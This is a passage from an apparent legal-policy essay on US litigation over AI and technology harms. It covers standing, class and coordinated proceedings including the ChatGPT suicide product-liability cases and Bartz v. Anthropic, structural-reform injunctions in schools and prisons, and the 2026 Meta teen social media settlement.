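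Ramakrishnan's suggestions include extra damages for a developer that failed to look for and report the harm it caused, or that did not hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers who had not hired such evaluators could be personally liable. Personal liability could work even when the company cannot pay the damages, because directors have their own money at stake. Still, Ramakrishnan thinks changes to liability cannot fully remove developers' reason to avoid learning about harm, and wants the law to require them to investigate, with independent people checking that they do.

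### Risks that have not injured anyone yet

Fear of a dangerous model is usually not enough for a negligence claim against its developer. To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must also show a concrete or imminent injury that results from the defendant's conduct and that a court could probably remedy.

The Supreme Court applied these rules strictly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A credit bureau's files had misleadingly suggested that 8,185 people might be on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The court let 1,853 of them seek damages because the bureau had sent their credit reports to other businesses. It did not let the other 6,332 do so, because the label had stayed in the bureau's files and, in the court's view, had not harmed them. The court said that a person facing an imminent and substantial risk of harm might still seek an injunction to prevent it.

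Standing is hard to establish for most frontier AI risks. A hospital may reasonably worry that attackers will use developer A's model to shut down its computers, but it can't say when the attack will come or whether the attackers will use A's model. If most attackers would switch to another model, A can also argue that an order against it would not make the hospital much safer. So standing is harder to establish when several companies contribute to a risk, even if the total danger is greater.

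State courts set their own rules on standing, and some are looser than the federal ones. Legislatures can also let officials sue over a broken safety rule before anyone is hurt, though someone has to write the rule first. Weil's near-miss damages would let an ordinary lawsuit account for part of an unrealised risk. The 100 people injured in the clinical trial can sue, and the jury would also consider the catastrophe that did not happen when deciding what the developer owes them.

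## Joining cases: coordinated proceedings and class settlements

Five hundred people who each lost $1,000 in the same way could split the cost of a $20,000 lawsuit for $40 each, though none would sue alone. Lawyers call this aggregation. American courts have several forms of it, which differ mainly in how much each person still has to prove individually.

### How courts join claims

In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue for everyone in the same position. A federal judge must first certify the class, which requires finding that it has too many members to bring into court one by one, that its members share questions of law or fact, and that the named plaintiffs have typical claims and will protect the others' interests. If the class seeks damages, the shared questions must also outweigh the individual ones. Members of a damages class get notice and can opt out, and the result binds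 everyone who stays in. The court decides once whether the defendant broke the law, and often only each member's share of the money is left to decide separately.

Joining cases works best when a company treated everyone alike. In October 2026 a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data, one of 13 new complaints against the company that Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. If OpenAI handled every child's data the same way, one finding could apply to all of them. A hiring tool that replaces a thousand managers similarly applies one scoring rule to every applicant. But a chatbot that replaces a web page gives each customer a different answer, so a court may have to read each conversation to learn who was misled.

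Federal courts can still join cases that are too varied for a class through multidistrict litigation. A panel of seven judges sends related lawsuits from around the country to one judge, who supervises discovery and rules on motions. Each plaintiff keeps a separate claim, and any case not resolved before trial returns to its original court to be tried. According to Law360's *Tremblay et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*, the panel sent a series of copyright suits against OpenAI to New York in April 2025. Magistrate Judge Wang's order that OpenAI keep users' chats came from that joint proceeding. California has a similar procedure, called coordination, for suits in different counties, but one judge can hear the cases for all purposes, including trial.

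One judge cannot try thousands of coordinated cases, so the judge picks a few for early trials, known as bellwethers. Each verdict binds only the parties to that trial, but other parties can use it to estimate what their claims are worth. Suppose juries reject three of five claims and award $2 million and $3 million in the other two. The average is $1 million, so lawyers with 1,000 similar cases might ask for about $1 billion. That average may be unreliable, because five trials are a small sample and a defendant can settle its worst cases before a jury hears them. In California's social media addiction litigation, which has nearly 3,000 cases, the judge chose a pool of three for the next round in March 2027, according to Daily Journal's *Judge sets two new social media addiction trials for 2027*.

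A settlement that follows bellwether cases normally binds only the plaintiffs who accept it. In lawsuits over the weedkiller paraquat, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Illinois (2026) ordered depositions after seeing "exceedingly high opt-out rates" from a proposed global settlement, and summoned a plaintiffs' lawyer to discuss his clients' refusals.

### The ChatGPT Product Liability Cases

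Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company. Fortune (2025) reported that seven more followed on 6 November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Eight days later, the lawyers behind those seven suits asked California's courts to coordinate all eight.

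The petitioners argued that every case concerned the same model, GPT-4o, and defendants, and that separate judges would probably give conflicting rulings on the same legal questions. They expected to question at least 20 company staff under oath, which would have meant at least 160 depositions if each of the eight cases had done so separately. They also cited a decision in which a California appeals court approved coordination of some 600 breast implant suits against several manufacturers with different designs. So California courts can put competing companies before one judge, although the ChatGPT petition named only OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman.

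OpenAI supported the petition, while the Raines and First County Bank, which represents the estate of a murdered woman, opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it on 3 February 2026. Reports differ on how many cases he joined, but the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists twelve: the original eight and four that plaintiffs filed later. He left out a thirteenth because the court had no confirmation that the lawyers had given proper notice of it. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), published the day before the written order, gives 13, probably because it counts that case. A March report in Mealey's (2026) gives 10 for an "initial batch" that the state's Judicial Council had taken up.

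Murphy also stayed all twelve cases until a permanent judge took over. The lawyers still had to discuss unfinished exchanges of evidence, but nobody could file a discovery motion or challenge a complaint. Coordination can save work overall but delay the plaintiffs who sued first, which may be why the Raines resisted it.

Judge Ethan Schulman now runs the proceeding. In August 2026 he appointed four co-lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, a liaison and a six-member steering committee, and warned them to work together "without undue disagreement or delay", according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The group had grown to 19 cases by the time one of the co-leads, Rachel Lanier, announced her appointment, according to her firm. Families who join later benefit from the committee's work but have less control over how their case is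 argued, so in Fuller's terms each of them takes part less directly.

Plaintiffs filed four more suits in San Francisco on 14 October. In one, Charbel Habib, from Lebanon, alleges that ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son Mathias into philosophical conversations that convinced him death was freedom. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, expects the case to join the others. The San Francisco Focal, a small local outlet, reported that there were 33 by 1 December (*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

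More than fifteen months after the Raines sued, a central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's lawyers call it "a software-based service". Schulman can answer that question for every family at once, and a single appeals district will review his rulings. But he cannot decide for all of them whether the chatbot caused the harm. OpenAI says that ChatGPT told Adam Raine more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Mathias Habib's lawyers say he had no history of mental health problems. A jury that believed both accounts might well compensate one family and not the other.

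### One killing in two courts

The estate of Suzanne Adams opposed coordination. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, on 5 August 2025. That December, her estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune (2025)). Soelberg's estate sued in federal court in San Francisco on 29 December. State coordination cannot include a federal case, so the two lawsuits went to different judges.

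OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss Soelberg's case or pause it until the state courts finished. Federal courts do this only in exceptional circumstances, and Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He thought the state case might not settle the federal one, because a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about. OpenAI might have known that its chatbot could endanger a user but not that it could endanger the user's mother. He added that overlapping lawsuits are common, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

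Two juries may therefore examine the same months of conversation. If the first finds GPT-4o defective, the other court may treat that point as settled, because OpenAI has already had a chance to contest it. If OpenAI wins the first trial, the other estate can probably still argue that the model was defective, because it took no part in that trial. A defendant facing separate suits thus has more to lose from an early defeat than to gain from an early win, which helps explain why OpenAI favoured coordination.

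Scattered litigation extends well beyond one family. Michigan Public (2026) reported seven federal suits by families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The families say OpenAI flagged the shooter's account and failed to alert the authorities. On 14 October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over its safety claims. They share lawyers, and their complaints have long identical passages, but each sued in their own state. With Florida, which had sued in June, nine state courts are now considering many of the same claims, as Bernard and Hendrix point out. No American procedure lets one judge take over cases from the courts of several states. The states may prefer this, since each keeps its own law and jury, but OpenAI could face nine different sets of demands about one chatbot.

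### Paying for pirated books

*Bartz v. Anthropic* shows how much a class action can achieve when the main question is the same for every member. Three authors sued Anthropic, which had built a library of millions of books partly by downloading them from pirate websites. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, but that this did not excuse keeping pirated copies in a permanent library. He then certified a class of copyright owners for the piracy claim. Anthropic's files could show whether it had downloaded a particular book.

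Copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work. The class covered roughly 500,000 books, so a jury could in theory have awarded $75 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book before legal fees, and to destroy the pirated files. Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025, and final approval was still pending that December, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Will Continue to Dominate California IP Litigation in 2026* (2025).

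The settlement compensated the class for piracy but did not resolve whether developers need permission to train on books. Because the parties settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's view of training, and other trial judges are free to disagree with him. The class excluded authors whose copyrights were not registered in time. Other developers gained a rough idea of what piracy might cost them, but under Alsup's reasoning they could buy a copy of each book, scan it and pay nothing more. The settlement left the polycentric question of what authors should earn from AI training to bargaining and later cases.

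### The lesson of asbestos

Asbestos was a much harder test, because builders and shipyard workers had handled insulation from several manufacturers, and those who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, often did so decades later. When Johns-Manville, the largest manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, plaintiffs turned to the remaining companies, and many of those failed too. In 1991 a committee of federal judges reported that legal costs exceeded victims' compensation by nearly two to one. The panel on multidistrict litigation sent the federal cases to one judge in Philadelphia that year, but the transfer did nothing for people who had not yet sued.

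Lawyers for both sides then tried to settle those future claims. Twenty companies agreed on a schedule of payments, such as $20,000 to $200,000 for mesothelioma, for a class that might include millions of people who had been exposed to asbestos but had not yet sued. The Supreme Court rejected the deal in *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997). Class members had been exposed to different products for different lengths of time, and some smoked, so their shared questions did not outweigh the individual ones. The court also found a conflict of interest. People who were ill wanted large payments immediately, while those who were still healthy needed a fund that would last and keep up with inflation, and nobody in the negotiations separately represented the healthy members.

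*Ortiz v. Fibreboard* (1999) concerned a settlement of about $1.5 billion from which class members could not opt out. The court rejected that settlement too. The parties themselves had set the limit on funds that defenders used to justify it, and Fibreboard would have kept nearly all of its own wealth while its insurers paid. The court also said asbestos litigation called for national legislation. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented in both cases, largely because victims were waiting years for money that mostly went to legal costs. Congress never created a national compensation fund, but a 1994 law let bankrupt asbestos companies move present and future claims into trusts. A sick worker may therefore have to apply to several trusts and sue whichever companies are still solvent.

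A chatbot settlement that tried to cover everyone a model might later harm would face the same objections. Bereaved families want compensation now, but future users would gain more from a safer design, and most don't know they have a stake in the case. Other users would lose something if the company made its chatbot colder or barred them from it, and neither group has a lawyer on the plaintiffs' steering committee.

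### Suing further up the chain

Legislators can make claims easier to join by holding the developer of a system liable instead of each business that uses it. If a biased hiring tool serves 1,000 employers, suits against the employers would involve 1,000 sets of decisions, while a suit against the developer would concern one design. *Mobley v. Workday* is already a suit of the second kind. In May 2025 the judge let other applicants over 40 join the age discrimination claim, though they had applied to different employers, because they shared a question about Workday's system. Legislators could also reduce what each person has to prove about causation, for example by setting a fixed penalty for using an unlawful tool.

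Both changes have drawbacks. A developer that pays for its customers' wrongs has a reason to supervise them, but the customers, including an app maker that switches off a safety filter, have less reason to be careful. A fixed penalty may also go to people whom the tool didn't harm.

Victims who join their claims can prove harm that none of them could prove alone. In the earlier example, 10 of developer A's 40 victims would have escaped harm if A had been careful, but nobody can say which 10. If the law allowed the 40 to recover as a group, and each had lost $100,000, A would pay $1 million and each victim would get $25,000. Legislators would probably have to authorise this, because federal class action rules cannot change anyone's underlying rights.

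Even group recovery leaves preventable harms uncompensated when the plaintiffs sue one company at a time. By the same calculation, B would pay for 5 of its 20 victims, so the two developers would pay for 15 harms in total, although 45 would have been avoided if both had taken care. To make them pay for the other 30, a court would need A and B in one case and a rule that held them liable for the harms they could have prevented together. That rule would still not cover harms by the remaining 15 attackers, who would have switched to another model anyway.

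## Court-ordered reform of institutions and its record

Joined cases usually end in payments, but some lawsuits lead a judge to supervise how an institution runs, occasionally for decades. American judges have used this process, called structural-reform litigation, on schools, prisons, mental hospitals, police forces and public housing. It is the main historical attempt to deal with polycentric problems in court.

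### School desegregation and a new kind of lawsuit

In 1955, a year after *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court left federal trial judges to end school segregation one district at a time. The task was polycentric, because moving a group of pupils fills some schools and empties others, requires moving teachers and buses, and leads some parents to leave.

For a decade after *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), judges made almost no progress in desegregating Southern schools. The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg reports in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that in the 1963–64 school year only 1.2% of Black children in eleven Southern states went to school with any white children. Many districts let families choose a school. After three years of this in New Kent County, Virginia, no white child had chosen the Black school, and 85% of Black children still attended it. In 1968 the Supreme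 Court rejected the county's plan and demanded one that would work. From then on judges had to look at results, so they had to keep cases open until the plans produced them.

Chayes, in *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (1976), argued that lawsuits to reform institutions had become a different kind of lawsuit. In a traditional lawsuit, two sides dispute a past event, the loser pays for the harm, and the judge's involvement ends. In what he called public law litigation, the parties change as the case goes on, they argue about the likely effects of various plans, and the judge stays on to manage the plan they negotiate. Chayes admitted that judges had long used most of these methods. Between 1870 and 1933, for example, they reorganised more than 1,000 railroads.

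Fuller had called such work parasitic because a judge who runs a school system relies on respect that courts earned by deciding ordinary disputes. Too much of this work, he argued, would use up that respect.

Chayes answered mainly by comparing courts with legislatures and agencies. Poor and unorganised people are often missing from a courtroom, but they rarely do better in a legislature or an agency. A judge can at least bring in more parties, appoint guardians for people nobody represents, and hire experts. A judge also has to respond when someone complains, which a bureaucracy may not do. Because the parties negotiate most of the remedy, the judge is less likely to disturb relationships that outsiders don't understand.

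The outcome of a negotiation depends on how well the negotiators represent the people it affects. In Norwalk, Connecticut, Black and Puerto Rican parents in a single class of plaintiffs disagreed over whether to keep a plan that bused only minority pupils.

The Yale law professor Owen Fiss went further in *The Forms of Justice* (1979). He thought a judge's job was to give meaning to public values such as equality, and that settling disputes was incidental to it. Large organisations can violate those values in ways that nobody can correct one incident at a time, so a judge needs the structural injunction, an order that reorganises the institution itself. He also held that spokespeople could stand in for the individual participation that Fuller emphasised. His argument is strongest when the Constitution already protects the value at stake. If the law has not yet ranked the competing interests,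 a judge who gives meaning to public values is choosing between those interests.

### From violation to exit

Easton's *The Dual Role of the Structural Injunction* describes the structural injunction as a hybrid that a judge assembles from devices such as required policy changes, continuing supervision and receivership, in which a court appointee takes over management.

Plaintiffs must first prove that the institution broke the law, and isolated incidents may not be enough. In a suit over police brutality in Philadelphia, the trial judge found a pattern and ordered the police to set up a better complaints procedure. The Supreme Court overturned the order in *Rizzo v. Goode* (1976). It accepted that 19 incidents had violated the Constitution, but found no evidence that senior officials had authorised or condoned them. Congress changed this for police forces in 1994 by letting the US Attorney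 General sue over a pattern or practice of violations.

The judge then usually asks the parties to draft a plan, and often asks the defendant to go first because its staff know the institution best. If the parties agree, the judge can enter the agreement as a consent decree, a settlement with the force of a court order. If they don't, the judge may appoint a special master, an outsider who gathers evidence, mediates and proposes terms. Masters drafted the school plan in Boston. In Louisville, the judge wrote the school plan himself at an informal working conference with school officials and the plaintiffs' lawyer.

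Monitoring takes up most of a decree's life. *Destabilization Rights* (Sabel and Simon, 2004) describes police decrees that require officers to record each stop, arrest and use of force, and the reason for it. If a squad's figures are unusually high compared with those of similar squads, a supervisor has to investigate. An independent monitor checks the records and reports to the judge. A study of Pittsburgh's decree found that supervisors managed officers very differently as a result and that public opinion of the police improved, but it could not directly measure what officers did on the street.

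Either side can ask the judge to change the terms of a decree. A 1969 decree required Chicago's housing authority to build three homes in mostly white neighbourhoods for each one it built in a mostly minority neighbourhood. The judge later reduced the ratio to one for one. More than thirty years after the original decision, only about 7% of the homes built under the court's receiver were in white neighbourhoods.

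Finally, the judge has to decide when to end court supervision. In a New York jail case that ended in 2002, the judge looked at injuries, how often guards used force, how long investigations took, and guards' sick days. The judge noted that the figures had improved but didn't explain why they were good enough. This weakness is common because the law defines a violation but not a well-run jail.

### California's prisons and Kansas City's schools

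California's prison cases show how long court-ordered reform can take. Prisoners sued over mental health care in 1990 and over medical care in 2001. The state settled the medical case in 2002. By 2005 the judge had found that the state wasn't keeping its promises, and that a prisoner was dying needlessly every six or seven days. He put the medical system under a receiver.

The prisoners' lawyers then argued that care could not improve while the prisons were so full. The prisons held about 156,000 people, nearly double their design capacity, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown v. Plata* (2011). A three-judge panel ordered the state to reduce its prison population to 137.5% of capacity within two years, which the panel thought could mean up to 46,000 fewer prisoners. The Supreme Court upheld the order by five votes to four.

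Deciding whom to release, what to build and whom to transfer is a polycentric problem, and the judges left it to the state. They set a population limit and told officials to write a plan for meeting it. California asked them to drop or change the order, and they refused in April 2013. They later extended the deadline to 2016, and the state got below the limit in early 2015. The order worked, but about three years late if the original two-year deadline is counted from the panel's first ruling.

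The order also moved some of the problem to county jails. California's main response was to send people convicted of lesser felonies there instead of to state prisons. Researchers at the Public Policy Institute of California estimated that jail populations rose by about one inmate for every three fewer in prison, so most of the reduction was a net drop in the number of people held. Prisoners' lawyers then sued several counties over health care in their jails. Mental health care in the state prisons stayed poor enough that in 2025, 35 years after the first suit, the judge in that case chose a receiver for it too.

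Schoenfeld's *Mass Incarceration and the Paradox of Prison Conditions Litigation* describes a Florida lawsuit whose supporters wanted the state to lock up fewer people. Politicians treated the suit as an order to build prisons, and it inadvertently contributed to mass incarceration. A state can end overcrowding by reducing the number of prisoners or by adding cells, and the law against overcrowding allows either.

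The most expensive school desegregation case was in Kansas City, Missouri. The suit began in 1977, and in 1984 a federal judge held that the state and the city's school district had never undone segregation. By then more than two-thirds of the district's pupils were Black, so reassigning pupils within the district could do little to integrate its schools. The judge couldn't order suburban districts to take part, because the Supreme Court had ruled in *Milliken v. Bradley* (1974), a Detroit case, that judges may not impose a remedy on neighbouring districts that did nothing wrong.

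The judge tried to attract suburban families instead, by making the city's schools better than theirs. The programme paid for a planetarium, a 25-acre farm and a model United Nations wired for translation. By 1995 it cost nearly $200 million a year. The district spent $9,412 per pupil, excluding buildings, while its suburban neighbours spent between $2,854 and $5,956. In *Missouri v. Jenkins* (1995), the Supreme Court held five to four that the judge had exceeded his authority, because he was trying to draw pupils from districts that had broken no law. The district lost its state accreditation in 2000, and court supervision ended in 2003, after 26 years.

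Few decrees cost this much, so the Kansas City decree is not typical. It does show how little a judge can do within one district when the plan depends on people who live in another.

Brennan Center researchers report that by the early 1980s at least 43 states had a prison under a court order or consent decree. Schlanger, in *The Just Barely Sustainable California Prisoners' Rights Ecosystem*, found that at about that time court orders covered jails holding 51% of jail inmates and prisons holding 43% of state prisoners. By 2005–06 those shares had fallen to 20% and 22%. In *Civil Rights Injunctions Over Time*, Schlanger (2006) found that lawsuits seeking such orders against jails and prisons continued at much the same rate until Congress restricted them in 1996, although many lawyers believed they had faded in the 1980s.

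These counts measure how many institutions were under orders, but not how much they improved. Sabel and Simon credit the early prison cases with substantial gains against practices such as torture and leasing out convicts as labour, which a judge could simply forbid.

### What the critics found

Donald Horowitz, a lawyer and political scientist, argued in *The Courts and Social Policy* (1977) that judges lack the means to make policy well. They see only the facts that litigants bring them, in cases that may not be typical, and they seldom learn what happened after they ruled. In one of his examples, a judge ordered the Washington, D.C., schools to bring spending on teachers in each elementary school within 5% of the average. Administrators complied largely by moving specialist teachers, such as art and music teachers, from school to school. In Horowitz's account, this met the target but did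 little for the poor children the judge meant to help.

Rosenberg doubts that courts can produce major social change without help from elected politicians. His best evidence is the share of Black children in the South who attended school with white children, which was 1.2% in 1963–64. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964, which let officials cut off federal money to segregated schools, and in 1965 it greatly increased that money. By 1972–73 the share was 91.3%.

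The timing strongly suggests that judges could not have done this alone, but it doesn't show that they contributed little. The steepest rise came between 1968 and 1972, when, as Sabel and Simon point out, federal judges were overseeing the desegregation of schools that millions of children attended. Officials could withhold money, and judges could write and enforce a plan for each district. Neither would probably have got as far without the other.

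Ross Sandler and David Schoenbrod, who had both brought reform suits as environmental lawyers, criticised such suits in *Democracy by Decree* (2003). They object in particular to consent decrees. A mayor may agree to one because settling is easier than fighting, or because a court order helps to get money from a reluctant legislature. Later mayors must then keep promises that they didn't make and that voters can't reverse. The result, they argue, is that a small group of plaintiffs' lawyers, agency staff and court appointees makes policy in private. Their main example is a 1979 case about New York City's delays in placing disabled children, which still bound the city more than twenty years later.

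Sabel and Simon sum up the early doubts about courts' capacity in two points. The first is that a court's power is too narrow, because an agency's problems are tied to institutions that aren't parties to the case. The second is that it is too shallow, because a judge can command the head of a prison system but not watch the guards. Kansas City is an example of the first problem, and Philadelphia's police are an example of the second.

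### Sabel and Simon's reply

Columbia law professors Charles Sabel and William Simon agree that much of this describes older decrees, in which a judge or master tried to write every necessary rule in advance. They think later decrees did better because judges stopped doing that. In these later decrees, the judge declares that the institution has failed and can't go on as before. Managers lose their independence and don't know what will replace it, so they have a reason to bargain with people they used to ignore. The parties agree on goals and ways to measure them, then revise both as they learn what works. Sabel and Simon call the underlying claim a destabilisation right, meaning a right to unsettle and open up a public institution that persistently falls below minimum standards and that ordinary politics can't correct.

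In the New York jail case, for example, the reporting system showed that many fights between guards and prisoners began when a prisoner refused to close the food slot in the cell door. Guards treated this as disruption and went in, but prisoners were often protesting because staff had ignored reasonable requests. The department responded with measures that no judge would have thought to order at the start. It retrained guards, assigned counsellors to the unit, and moved prisoners who kept refusing to cells designed to reduce contact with guards.

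The approach partly answers Fuller's objection, since the judge no longer has to work out the right solution. Managers adjust one thing, see what else changes and adjust again, much as Fuller's football coach does. But this works only if managers are able and willing to adjust.

Sabel and Simon praised California's 2002 settlement over prison medical care, which contained almost no direct commands. The state would write its own policies, and experts accepted by both sides would score its performance on about 125 points. Three years later the judge put the system under a receiver. He had at least learned from the experts' reports how bad things were, so the measuring worked, but the planning and revising didn't.

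Sabel and Simon say that their evidence is inconclusive and that the older kind of order is sometimes better. They think a judge should simply forbid bad practices that are few and easy to describe, as judges did in many rural Southern school districts. They also cite the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild, who found that judges gave specific orders quickly in the most successful Northern desegregation cases, such as Wilmington, Delaware, while consulting everyone slowed desegregation in Boston. Sabel and Simon suspect that geography mattered more, because Wilmington's plan covered several districts and Boston's covered only one.

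### Legal limits since 1996

The Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996 requires any order or settlement about prison conditions to go no further than necessary to correct the violation. Officials can have an order ended after two years unless the judge finds that a violation continues. Only a special three-judge court may limit a prison's population, and only if overcrowding is the primary cause of the violation, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *California Systemic Prison Cases* explains. California's prisoners met those conditions, so the Act didn't end large cases. But two years is too short to repair a bad prison, and proving the violation again is expensive. Sabel and Simon suggest that the parties agree on measurements and a minimum score, so that a score below the minimum can serve as proof that the violation continues.

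In *Horne v. Flores* (2009), the Supreme Court made it easier for officials in other fields to get out of old orders. A court had ordered Arizona to spend more on teaching children who were learning English. By five to four, the Supreme Court told judges to ask whether the state was still breaking federal law, even if the state had not done everything the order required. Its reasons were similar to Sandler and Schoenbrod's, including the danger that officials will bind their successors.

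In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held by six to three that federal judges probably have no power to issue orders broader than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. Several judges had issued nationwide injunctions against President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship. An order may still help other people if their relief can't be separated from the plaintiffs'. The Court's example was an order to turn down loud music at night, which helps the whole street even if only one neighbour sued. Plaintiffs can also still bring class actions.

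A court order against an AI developer could protect every user or only the plaintiff. If the only way to protect the plaintiff is to retrain the model, every user gets the safer model. If the developer can instead put parental controls on one family's account, a federal judge may have no reason to order more.

### Applying this to a private AI developer

Most of these decrees rested on the Constitution, which binds governments but generally not private companies. A plaintiff suing an AI developer needs a tort or a statute, and has to explain why damages would not be enough. Courts have restructured private companies too. Besides the railroads, Sabel and Simon list oil, tobacco, cement and film companies that courts restructured under antitrust law. In those cases a statute already set out what the company must not do. No federal statute yet does that for the safety of AI models, so a judge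 would have to draw much of the standard from general duties of reasonable care. A developer can also raise the First Amendment against some changes to a chatbot, a defence that prison systems don't have.

In other ways a company is an easier defendant. *Horne* protects elected officials and the states, and a new chief executive can't argue that voters chose a different policy. The Prison Litigation Reform Act doesn't apply. Shallow power is also less of a problem, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, while a prison director has to persuade thousands of guards. A fault in a model is more like a policy than like one officer's misconduct, so 19 harmful conversations might be better evidence of a general problem than 19 beatings were in Philadelphia. The developer could still answer that 19 is a tiny number among millions of conversations.

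An AI company's customers can also leave, unlike prisoners. Prisoners' confinement was one reason judges stepped in, and it also meant that an order to improve their medical care reached the people it was for. Court supervision of a company should be less necessary because a developer that treats its users badly can lose them. This doesn't help people who never chose the product, such as patients in a hospital that attackers shut down with a model's help. Users may also leave because of the remedy, and a teenager whose chatbot becomes more cautious can switch to another site the same evening, far more easily than white families who had to sell a house to move away from city schools.

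The narrowness of a court's power is therefore a greater problem for AI than it was for schools. Judges have at least partly overcome it in housing. In 1975 New Jersey's Supreme Court held that Mount Laurel could not use its zoning rules to keep out poorer people, and that each town had to allow its fair share of the region's cheaper housing. Each town had good reason to resist, since its neighbours would have to allow any housing it refused. In 1983 the court assigned all such cases to three judges, one for each region. It also let builders who won a case go ahead with their projects, which gave them a reason to sue towns that resisted. When a civil rights group sued 23 towns, one of the judges made all the parties' planning experts work out a formula for dividing the need for cheaper housing among towns, and courts then used it across the state. In 1985 legislators created an agency to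 take over most of the work.

Sabel and Simon cite an estimate that New Jersey's court-ordered housing system added about 40,000 affordable homes by 2001, though it doesn't seem to have integrated the suburbs. They think it fair to call the system a marginal success. It achieved this much because one court had authority over every town involved, and no town could leave the state. No court has such authority over every AI developer.

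## Court-supervised redesign of technology companies

State attorneys general ran into the same limit when they sued Meta. A judgment could change Facebook and Instagram, but teenagers also use TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat. The settlement that ended the case in August 2026 therefore includes terms that depend on what Meta's rivals do. It is the most deliberate attempt so far to address an interlinked risk through a court order.

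### The case against Meta

In October 2023 a group of states sued Meta in federal court in northern California. They alleged that the company had broken state consumer protection laws by designing its apps to hook young people and misleading the public about the dangers, and that it had violated a federal privacy statute by collecting data on children under 13. Meta denied the claims. In June 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to end the case before trial because the two sides disputed whether Meta had deceived people, whether its designs were harmful and what it knew about its youngest users, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

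Meta had lost two jury trials by then, one in New Mexico and one in Los Angeles. The Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable in March for designing addictive features and awarded the plaintiff $6 million. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube had settled with one Kentucky school district, which had sought more than $60 million for a 15-year programme to counteract the effects of social media on its pupils. Another 1,200 districts were still suing.

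The states' trial began on 18 August, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey going first as a bellwether. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had just begun to testify, according to PBS, when the parties settled on 26 August. Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal within hours.

Under the test in the parties' *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), a judge should enter a consent judgment that is fair, reasonable and lawful, falls within the general scope of the complaint, and furthers the aims of the laws behind it. Courts presume that a deal is valid if the parties bargained for it at arm's length, and these parties had negotiated for more than two years with the help of technical experts. So the judge did not have to decide whether two hours a day is the right limit for a 15-year-old, or where teenagers would go once they reached it. The parties settled those questions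 by bargaining, which Fuller thought suited to polycentric problems, but only Meta and the attorneys general took part. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that a consent decree may go further than a judge could go after a trial, which helps explain how this one could include terms about Meta's competitors.

Published accounts differ on how many states signed the settlement. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) lists 51 attorneys general, from 47 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands. The California Attorney General's Office also gives 51. Meta's figure of 52 makes sense if it includes Texas, which reached its own agreement for just over $1 billion. The Texas Tribune (2026) gives 33, but it counts the states behind the federal lawsuit, and more joined the settlement. The multistate deal is worth up to $17.1 billion, of which about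 $12 billion is guaranteed. The $18 billion in many headlines includes Texas.

### What Meta has to change

In the participating states, Facebook and Instagram must by default limit users under 18 to two hours a day across both apps and block them between midnight and 6 a.m. Teenagers need a parent's permission to turn off the daily limit. Direct messages are exempt from the daily limit and the night block. The apps must also mute most notifications during school hours and hide like counts on posts. Most terms last ten years, according to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), and PPC Land (2026) reports that Meta has six months to change its products.

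The settlement's limits for teenagers work only if Meta knows which users are teenagers. Within a year, it must be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart with set levels of accuracy (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Adults misclassified as teenagers will have to prove their age or accept the limits, so this requirement also affects people whom nobody accused Meta of harming.

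Other protections are optional. Teenagers or their parents can choose a feed that Meta's algorithms have not personalised, and can turn off video autoplay. Researchers at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, who have reviewed nearly 100 remedies in technology cases, favour safer defaults, and Meta's own records support that view. Fewer than 2% of eligible users took up some of its earlier optional tools, so the time limits and hidden likes will probably matter much more than the optional feed. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that the deal also does not address some harmful design features, such as the endless scroll.

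An independent auditor, whom Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must both approve, will check compliance. The auditor can question Meta's staff, inspect its systems, read raw data and internal documents, and report concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. The audits run for five years, according to the privacy group EPIC's statement *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), so the states will have to find violations by other means for roughly the second half of the decade.

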